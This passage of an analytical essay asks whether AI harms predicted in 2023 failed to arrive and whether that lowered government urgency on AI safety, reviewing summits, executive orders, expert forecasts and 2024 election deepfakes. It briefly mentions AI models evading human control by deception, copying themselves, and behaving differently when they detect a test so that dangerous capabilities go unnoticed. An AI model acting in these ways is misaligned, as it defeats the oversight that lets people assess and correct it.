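# Predicted AI harms that did not arrive, and the decline of policy urgency after 2023

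## How AI safety rose and fell as a policy priority after 2023

In 2023, governments came to use "AI safety" to mean the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. That harm could come from people misusing a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen, or from developers losing control of a system. For roughly a year and a half, officials in Washington, London and several other capitals treated AI safety as a high priority. In 2025, many of them gave it less priority and talked instead about investment, adoption and the race with China.

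A common explanation for the decline is that politicians lost interest after the expected dates of AI disasters passed and little happened. People had warned that elections would be swamped by deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video of a person, made or altered with AI) and that terrorists would make biological weapons with a chatbot's help. They had also warned of disaster once companies released open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

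The proposed explanation is that the non-arrival of predicted harms lowered policy urgency. *Policy urgency* is how high a problem ranks on governments' agendas, as seen in laws, orders, budgets, summits and speeches. A government shows more urgency by founding an institute to work on a problem than by giving it a line in a strategy paper. *Non-arrival* means that a predicted harm has not visibly occurred by the expected date, as when a forecaster says a faked video will swing a November election and the month ends with no sign that one did.

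### The rise, 2023 to 2024

Researchers and companies raised the alarm before governments did. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, starts the story in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry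 Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and wrote that the technology "might one day" pose the danger, but the statement gave no date.

Five months later President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it he wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely. The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Much of it dealt with discrimination, jobs, privacy and consumer protection. The part that bears on severe harm covered what Biden called dual-use foundation models, which are large general models that perform well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily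 modify to do so. He gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control by deception.

Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and the results of safety tests. Until officials settled on a better criterion, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

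The test results are an example of a *capability indicator*, a measure of what a model can do rather than of harm it has caused. One such indicator is a score on an exam about virology laboratory work. A more demanding indicator measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other tools such as the internet. If students complete a laboratory procedure six times in ten with a chatbot and five times in ten with a search engine, the uplift is one success in ten attempts. Officials can gather both kinds of evidence before anyone gets hurt. Biden's reporting duty depended on what models might do, so it could apply even if no one had been harmed.

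Two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was an example in 2023 but no longer is. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and calls the work of understanding these risks "especially urgent".

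The Bletchley summit was the first in a series on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the later Paris summit, described the aims of the series in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Governments wanted firmer science on frontier risks, so they commissioned an International AI Safety Report. They also wanted companies to present their safety plans at the summits and improve on them, and they hoped to build cooperation across geopolitical divides.

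The second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, delivered some of this. Sixteen companies from the United States, China and elsewhere promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Safety was already one of three aims in the declaration's title while urgency was still near its height, which does not quite fit MacCarthy's memory of a meeting almost exclusively about safety.

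### The fall, 2025 to early 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items he cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons for the cancellations were diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and the burden of regulation on business, and none was specific to AI. In a replacement order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January, he called earlier AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. He did not mention predicted AI harms in either order.

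France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that safety work was physically displaced, with organisations presenting their research on security threats in hotels around the city and the new International AI Safety Report discussed in a back room. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

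Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement, apparently for different reasons. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security, which is closer to a complaint that the statement lacked urgency. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

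By June 2025, the change had reached the Group of Seven. In 2023 its members wrote a code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that their 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The statement's main remaining concerns were strain on power grids and the risk of being excluded from AI's benefits.

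The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the main scientific product of the Bletchley process, came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States, which had backed the first edition a year earlier, commented on drafts but declined to back the final text. Its reasons are unclear. The administration was leaving other international bodies and agreements around the same time, so the refusal may be weak evidence of its view of AI risk in particular.

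Urgency declined unevenly and did not disappear. Kraus noted that American states went on passing AI laws and that several national safety institutes kept testing models together. In June 2026 Trump himself signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) stress in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rules out any licensing requirement. They also report that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that July, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

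Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that by September AI was a major topic at the UN General Assembly and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. Trump was calling for AI to stay "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that few others still agreed with the White House that governments should set no ground rules. So policy urgency did decline in 2025, but unevenly, and most of all in Washington.

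### The explanation as a chain of five steps

The claim that non-arrival produced this decline has five parts:

1. Someone warns that AI will cause a particular harm by a particular time.
2. The time passes and the harm is not visible.
3. Journalists, experts and the public read the silence as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.
4. Officials cite that reading when they argue for fewer rules or other priorities.
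5. Policy urgency falls.

The explanation that policy urgency fell because predicted harms did not arrive has several steps, and it fails if any one of them is wrong. The first is that people expected harm by a certain time, but the most famous warnings of 2023 gave no deadline. The extinction statement had no dates, and at Bletchley governments wrote of "potential" harm from capabilities that might match or exceed those of the best models of the day. A quiet 2024 could not refute either text, because neither made a prediction about 2024. If the explanation is right, either the warnings that mattered were narrower ones with dates, or people heard the undated ones as if they had dates.

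The second step produces a *quiet record*, a period in which observers find few or no serious harms of a given kind. Two years without a known AI-assisted biological attack would be a quiet record for that harm, whatever happened with fraud or hacking in the same period.

Steps three and four are claims about what people thought and said, and the history so far gives them little support. Trump did not cite a lack of AI harms in his two orders of January 2025. MacCarthy, who was delighted by the turn in Paris, did not cite one either. He thought extinction fears had been speculative from the start and distracted from "real and urgent risks", among which he counted weapons built by non-experts, disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack. People can therefore welcome the end of "AI safety" without believing that any forecast has failed.

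The difficulty at the fifth step is that other causes could also explain the decline in urgency. Kraus offers four: the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical rivalry, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Kraus does not list the failure of predicted harms to arrive, but AI's record of success is closely related, since it is easy to stop worrying about a technology that looks useful and has not visibly hurt many people.

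### Cause and justification

Whether the absence of predicted harms caused the decline in policy urgency and whether it would have justified one are separate questions, though people who argue about this period often confuse them. A driver who goes a year without an accident may stop wearing a seat belt as a result, but the accident-free year doesn't justify the change. Or suppose careful trials showed that chatbots give no help to would-be poisoners, and a new government dropped the subject merely because its predecessor had cared about it. Lower concern about poisoning would then be reasonable, but neither the trials nor the absence of attacks would have caused it.

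Testing whether the absence of predicted harms reduced policy urgency requires evidence about timing, what officials said and read, and whether countries with similarly few harms behaved alike. France does not fit this explanation well. Kraus points out that it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, when forecasts had hardly had time to fail.

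How much reassurance a quiet period justifies depends on how often the people who warned of the harm expected it to happen. A *hazard rate* is the probability that a harm occurs in a given period, such as a year. If the hazard rate of a disaster is 10% a year, the probability of two quiet years in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so two quiet years are little reason to relax. If the rate were 60%, that probability would be only 16%, and two quiet years would be a good reason to doubt the original estimate.

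Even when a harm does occur, AI may not be to blame. *Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds to what was already possible without it. A chatbot that repeats a recipe found in chemistry textbooks adds almost none. A harm may also fail to occur because somebody prevented it. In popular use, the *prevention paradox* means that successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been real. For example, after vaccination eliminates measles from a town, parents there may begin to question the need for the vaccine. Something similar could be true of AI and biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Whether those safeguards prevented any harm is much harder to establish.

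Governments could also wait for a *warning shot*, a harm or near miss too small to be catastrophic but clear enough to show that a catastrophe is possible. An AI agent shutting down one hospital's computers for a day might count as one. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in RUSI's commentary that a major security incident might make AI risk a higher priority again. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar conclusion in its first report, in July 2026.

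### Four ways a harm can be missing

"It didn't happen" can describe four different situations, and they support different conclusions.

The harm may truly not have occurred, perhaps because nobody tried to cause it or because those who tried failed. People usually have this case in mind, and it most directly lowers the estimated chance of the harm, by an amount that depends on the hazard rate.

A predicted harm may have occurred but been small. For example, a faked recording of a candidate might circulate for an afternoon and reach a few thousand people without changing the election result. The forecast was then right about the event but wrong about its size, so it makes sense to revise the expected damage, not the expectation that people will attempt such things.

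The predicted harms may have occurred unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The small number of recorded cases may therefore reflect incomplete counting. Testers can also miss a dangerous capability before release, because more models now distinguish a test from real use. Unseen harms are no reason for less concern, but newspaper readers cannot tell them apart from harms that never happened.

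A predicted harm may also arrive late. If a forecaster expects a harm in 2024 and it arrives in 2026, the danger was real but the timing was wrong, and that error should count against the next forecast. When the deadline passes, nobody can tell whether the harm is late or will never come. Biden's October 2023 executive order, for example, listed powerful AI hacking among the dangers, but little of it was visible when Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real operations. Since those tools were mainly assisting human attackers, the harm was arguably both late and smaller than the one Biden had described.

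## Who predicted near-term harm, and what exactly they said

The experts and officials who warned about AI in 2023 said several different things, though people often remember their warnings as a single prediction that AI would do something terrible within a couple of years. A quiet 2025 counts against only some of these warnings. Most of them fall into four types, which differ in what would count as a failed prediction.

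- A harm by a date, such as "faked videos will decide the November election". The forecaster has missed if the date passes and people who looked carefully cannot find the harm. Someone who gave the harm a 20% chance has not missed in the same way, because such forecasts should come to nothing four times in five.
- A capability by a date, such as "by 2026 a chatbot will be able to talk a novice through making a pathogen". A lack of attacks does not settle this, because an ability can exist without anybody using it. The forecaster has missed if tests at that date show that models cannot do it.
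- A harm if nothing is done. The forecaster has clearly missed only if everyone did nothing and the harm still stayed away. Once a government or company has acted, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the action worked, which also makes such a warning easy to excuse afterwards.
- A danger with no date. No quiet year can refute it, though evidence that the danger could not come about as described would weaken it. It gives officials little help in deciding when to act.

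### Matt Clifford's two years

In June 2023 Matt Clifford was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a government taskforce for large language models. He also chaired Aria, a public agency that funds research. On 5 June, six days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, he gave an interview to the broadcaster TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* has long extracts from the interview.

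Clifford said that people could already use AI to devise "new recipes for bio weapons" and to mount large cyberattacks. He said that biological and cyber threats "could kill many humans – not all humans", based on where he expected models to be in two years. He placed the idea that computers would surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". When asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was "not zero".

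His two-year claim was about the dangerous capabilities models would have by June 2025. He did not say that anyone would use them to kill, but a listener could easily have missed the distinction because "could kill many humans" and "two years" came in the same sentence.

The headlines left out most of Clifford's caveats. McShane (2023) wrote in *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*, published by the radio station LBC, that this might happen "in as little as two years". RNA News used the date Clifford had called bullish in its headline, *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*. The business site Verdict reported that society might have just two years to save the world. It also misreported his estimate of the extinction risk as "zero", which made him sound calmer than he was.

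Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. In a Twitter post that Verdict quoted, he still called the short- and long-term risks real, but said there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that he left Aria in September 2026 after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic.

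### Dario Amodei's two to three years

Seven weeks after Clifford gave his opinion on television, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) drew on six months of work with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI systems could fill in the steps of making a biological weapon that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks and that normally require a specialist.

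Amodei reported that the systems of the day could supply some of those parts, "but incompletely and unreliably". That is much weaker than Clifford's remark about recipes "today", which was probably an overstatement unless he meant "recipes" very loosely. Extending the trend, Amodei wrote that without suitable safeguards there was "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack.

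Amodei forecast a "substantial risk" that AI would have this capability by some point between July 2025 and July 2026 if safeguards were not in place. That condition makes the forecast harder to check, because Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse some dangerous requests and other companies added safeguards later. A fair test would therefore measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. It would also have to account for Amodei not putting a number on "substantial risk".

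He said explicitly that the timing was an extrapolation. By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He multiplied these rates together and expected the resulting rapid progress to carry over into biology. The extension to biology is the weak point, because a model can improve steadily on average and still lack the one piece of practical knowledge that an attacker needs.

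The press simplified Amodei too, though less than it had Clifford. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that he feared such weapons "in as little as two years", which keeps the early end of his range and drops the condition. Reporters were probably not solely responsible for the omission, because the condition is also missing from his spoken remarks as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. In those remarks he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" and called this a grave threat to national security.

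Yoshua Bengio, who testified at the same hearing, was mainly concerned with how soon AI would match humans' general abilities. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that he and his fellow 2018 Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had all revised their estimates of when that would happen. Experts had previously put it decades or even centuries away.

About three years after the testimony, Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here". His main example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote only that the biological risks "may soon follow", so even he did not describe the biological danger as having fully arrived.

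### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* said governments should act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". That puts the deadline at about the end of April 2026.

Anthropic cited capability indicators as evidence. On a test of real-world coding problems, the best score it cited had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science exam, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to human experts' 81.2%. Anthropic described the actual uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "still relatively small" but growing rapidly. It recalled its earlier two-to-three-year warning and judged that the world was now substantially closer to such risks. It acknowledged that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers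 will arrive".

Anthropic warned of harm if nothing was done, and the eighteen months was the time governments had to prepare. ZDNET's *Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe if governments don't regulate in 18 months* (2024) included that condition, but the headline could lead readers to think that a disaster was due soon after the eighteen months ended.

Judging the warning now requires deciding whether governments acted. According to Amodei, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make developers more open about their safety procedures, and Illinois followed in early 2026. Anthropic had asked for this kind of transparency, but also for rules that reward companies for better safety practices, ideally in federal law. Amodei was still calling for binding federal rules in 2026. Because governments did only part of what Anthropic wanted, the presence or absence of serious harm in 2026 would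 not clearly show whether the warning was right.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The warning that came closest to predicting a harm by a given date was about false information. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024*, released on 10 January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The Forum wrote that the link between falsified information and unrest "will take centre stage" amid elections in several major economies.

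The ranking came from a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 specialists and leaders. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, respondents judged how severe each risk would be over one, two and ten years. Severity is different from the likelihood of a particular event, so a respondent could put disinformation first because it was already doing damage everywhere, without expecting a faked video to decide any election. AI was also only part of the worry, since people can spread disinformation without it.

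The ranking would look wrong if, by early 2026, false information had plainly done less harm than the risks placed below it. The sentence about elections is easier to check against what happened in 2024. Disinformation warnings were unusual in this respect because an election sets a date by which to check them, even when the speaker named none.

### Yudkowsky, Leahy and the undated warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He gave a rough timeline in a February 2024 Guardian interview, excerpted by the research blog beSpacific. He said humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years" and added, "Could be two years, could be 10." His central guess therefore falls around 2029 and his earliest in February 2026. Humanity's survival through 2025 doesn't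 refute his prediction, and survival through 2026 would rule out only the earliest part of his range.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, gave odds on the arrival of a capability, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He did so in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), recorded before that year's big public letters. By AGI he meant AI with whatever humans have that chimpanzees lack. Faced with the problem of how proteins fold, such a system would invent the specialised program that solves it. He gave a 30% chance of AGI in the next four or five years (by 2027 or 2028), 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He called this his "joke timeline" and said that predicting intelligence was something of a fool's errand.

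He was more pessimistic about survival. Techdirt's *2024*, a year-end review by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes him as not expecting humanity to get through the century alive, and adding, "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade!" The first remark is a forecast of harm by 2100, but the second only expresses doubt about the years to 2030 and is hardly a prediction.

The extinction statement of May 2023 gave no date for the danger, which made it easy for people with very different expectations to sign.

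### The numbers forecasters gave

Most of these warnings do not include probabilities. Two large exercises do, and their near-term figures are far lower than a reader of the headlines would expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the median answers on AI:

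| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the AI experts, the more worried group, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at about one in 290. If that risk is spread evenly over eight years, their forecast implies a roughly 99.9% chance of no such catastrophe through the end of 2025. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of 10% of humanity, so an attack that killed a million people would have fallen far short of it, even though it would have confirmed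 Clifford's fear.

Participants who expected little harm argued that killing nearly everyone would be hard to organise, that people would defend themselves, and that society would not hand critical systems to AI. Some also gave low forecasts partly because they expected regulation to reduce the risk, so those forecasts were partly conditional too.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The participants who did best on short-range questions did not lean either way on long-range risk, so the results give little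 help in deciding whether to trust the superforecasters or the more worried domain experts about disasters.

The other exercise was a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. But the dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

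The researchers' answers about harm mostly concerned the long run. Their median probability that human-level AI would eventually lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the thirty years to 2053, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information such as deepfakes, and 73% did so for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from these answers whether respondents thought a scenario likely or merely terrible.

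Many specialists expected little harm and said so at the height of the alarm. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers. Only 327 of about 6,300 people took part, and 64% rejected the idea that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. Hadshar lists published estimates of extinction risk from AI, including one by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% risk of a somewhat broader kind of disaster over the same period.

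### Did anyone predict a catastrophe by 2025?

| Who | When | Type of claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | Harm by a date, at 0.35% | 2030 |
| Connor Leahy | January 2023 | Capability by a date (AGI), at 30% and 50% | 2027–28 and 2030–35 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Danger with no date | None |
| Matt Clifford | June 2023 | Capability by a date | June 2025 |
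| Amodei | July 2023 | Capability by a date, if no guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Capability by a date, at 10% and 50% | 2027 and 2047 |
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | Severity ranking, close to harm by a date | January 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | February 2024 | Harm by a date, loosely | 2026 to 2034 |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Harm if nothing is done | April 2026, for governments to act |

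None of these people forecast an AI catastrophe by the end of 2025. Only Clifford's date and the early end of Amodei's range fall in that year, and both men were talking about what models would be able to do. Somebody less well known may have made such a prediction, but Weiss-Blatt does not quote one, although she regards the episode as a panic and had reason to quote the most extreme forecasts. The earliest date among her quotations is Leahy's doubt about the decade. She also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that there would be no humans left "in the not-too-distant future" but gave no year.

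One reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's article nonetheless remembered predictions "throughout 2023" that AI would drive humanity extinct in 2024, and expected the doomsayers to move the date. Another called it "an incredible strawman" to suggest that people had feared such things within twelve months. The second reader's account is closer to the record, at least for predictions by well-known people.

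Journalists contributed a good deal to the false memory. They were mainly responsible in Clifford's case, because they reported his expectation about models as a countdown. Amodei, however, told senators in writing that he saw "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security over the next 2 to 3 years", so people could reasonably expect some sign of the threat by 2026.

Policy proposals may also have implied deadlines. Weiss-Blatt lists several plans to restrict models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, including one from the Center for AI Safety that, she writes, would have covered Meta's Llama 2. She reads such thresholds as claims that doom lay just past them, which would make every uneventful release above a threshold a failed prediction. The people who proposed the thresholds could answer that they were marking the point past which they could not rule out danger,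 much as a speed limit does not imply that everyone who breaks it will crash.

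## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

When the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the top short-term risk in January 2024, a crowded election year was beginning. Łabuz and Nehring (2026), in *On the way to deep fake democracy*, cite an estimate that major elections that year would affect 3.65 billion people. Many of those who worried about deepfakes had roughly this sequence in mind:

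1. Someone makes a convincing fake of a candidate, quickly and for almost nothing.
2. They release it in the last days or hours before the vote.
3. The candidate, journalists and fact-checkers have no time to correct it.
4. Enough people switch their vote or stay at home to change the result.

Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described "the nightmare situation" in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* as a "bombshell" image, video or recording coming out on election day or within a day of it. Legal scholars call such moments "decisional checkpoints" because people are about to make a choice they cannot take back.

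The fourth step is much harder than the first three. The fake has to reach people who might still change their minds, they have to believe it, and the race has to be close.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. A Democratic political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The consultant later said he had done it to raise the alarm about AI.

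The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. The commission also banned AI-generated voices in robocalls on 8 February 2024.

The first two steps of the feared sequence happened almost exactly as imagined. The third did not, because PolitiFact published a fact-check on 22 January, the day before the vote. Nobody has shown that the call changed turnout. To be fooled, a voter had to believe that the president was phoning personally to ask them not to vote. Because the call was a fixed recording, the consultant could have hired a voice impersonator instead. Tuquero observed that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

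### What researchers counted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They sorted the entries by intent, counting a fake video of a candidate saying something he never said as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly translated speech or a chatbot error. They found that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive, including one in which a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

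Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated the cost of making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive items without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost was never more than a few hundred dollars, so AI added little risk. They argue that spreading falsehoods has always been harder than making them, and that the people who accept them mostly agree with the message already.

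The cost estimate prices one fake at a time, but AI's advantage is larger for someone who wants a thousand versions in a dozen languages. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast, although they had little room to pick favourable cases because they worked through somebody else's complete list. The small total surprised them, and they acknowledged that the database might have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries.

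The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, collected nearly 1,000 falsehoods of every kind about the US election and found AI in about 6% of them. "Cheap fakes", which people make by editing or miscaptioning real material with ordinary tools, were seven times as common. One slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Neither figure measures harm directly, since a single fake can reach millions of people.

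The timing of the deepfakes is a better test of the bombshell theory. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 414 items from a database of political deepfakes, fact-checking organisations and news alerts. They dropped items that had gone offline, fell outside May to December 2024 or did not come from a major social network, which left 231 deepfakes: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

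The number of fakes jumped in August, not in early November, when a jump would be expected if people had been saving them for the last moment. Of the 231 fakes, 149 appeared in the six days between 14 and 20 August, just before the Democratic convention, including 50 on 18 August alone. The researchers found no build-up before the autumn debates, and in the week before Election Day they recorded no deepfakes aimed at just one of the two parties. They thought the pattern looked more like many people taking advantage of big events than like a coordinated campaign.

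Some of these fakes reached very large audiences, with average views peaking at 79.9 million on 21 July, the day Biden left the race. Deepfakes posted in the week before a major campaign event drew 34,193 likes on average, against 16,740 for the rest. Of the five kinds of engagement measured, only likes showed a statistically significant difference, and before the Democratic convention the pattern reversed. People can also like a deepfake without believing it. Researchers at Purdue University, who keep the database that Postiglione and colleagues used, told Tuquero that most of its deepfakes were satire.

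The sample probably understates the worst material. It excludes 59 items that were no longer online and lacks engagement figures for 45 others, which moderators or users had since removed or hidden. The posts that moderators removed may well have been among the more deceptive ones.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the French and EU elections of June and July combined, according to Europarabct, a security-studies site. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024. He said this was because there was little AI material compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers,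 and because the people who consumed it tended to agree with it already.

By contrast, *France*, from the German foreign policy think tank DGAP, drew on 482 news articles and called AI "a significant force" in the two French elections of 2024. But it counted more kinds of activity, including attempts at foreign interference, parody and the profiling of voters, and AI can be widely used in a campaign without changing who wins.

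### Slovakia and Turkey

The strongest evidence for the feared sequence comes from Slovakia in 2023, where the first three steps all happened. Two days before the parliamentary election that September, an audio clip appeared on social media in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to rig the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. Slovakia bans campaigning and political reporting in the last 48 hours before a vote, so the people who could have exposed the fake had very little room to do it.

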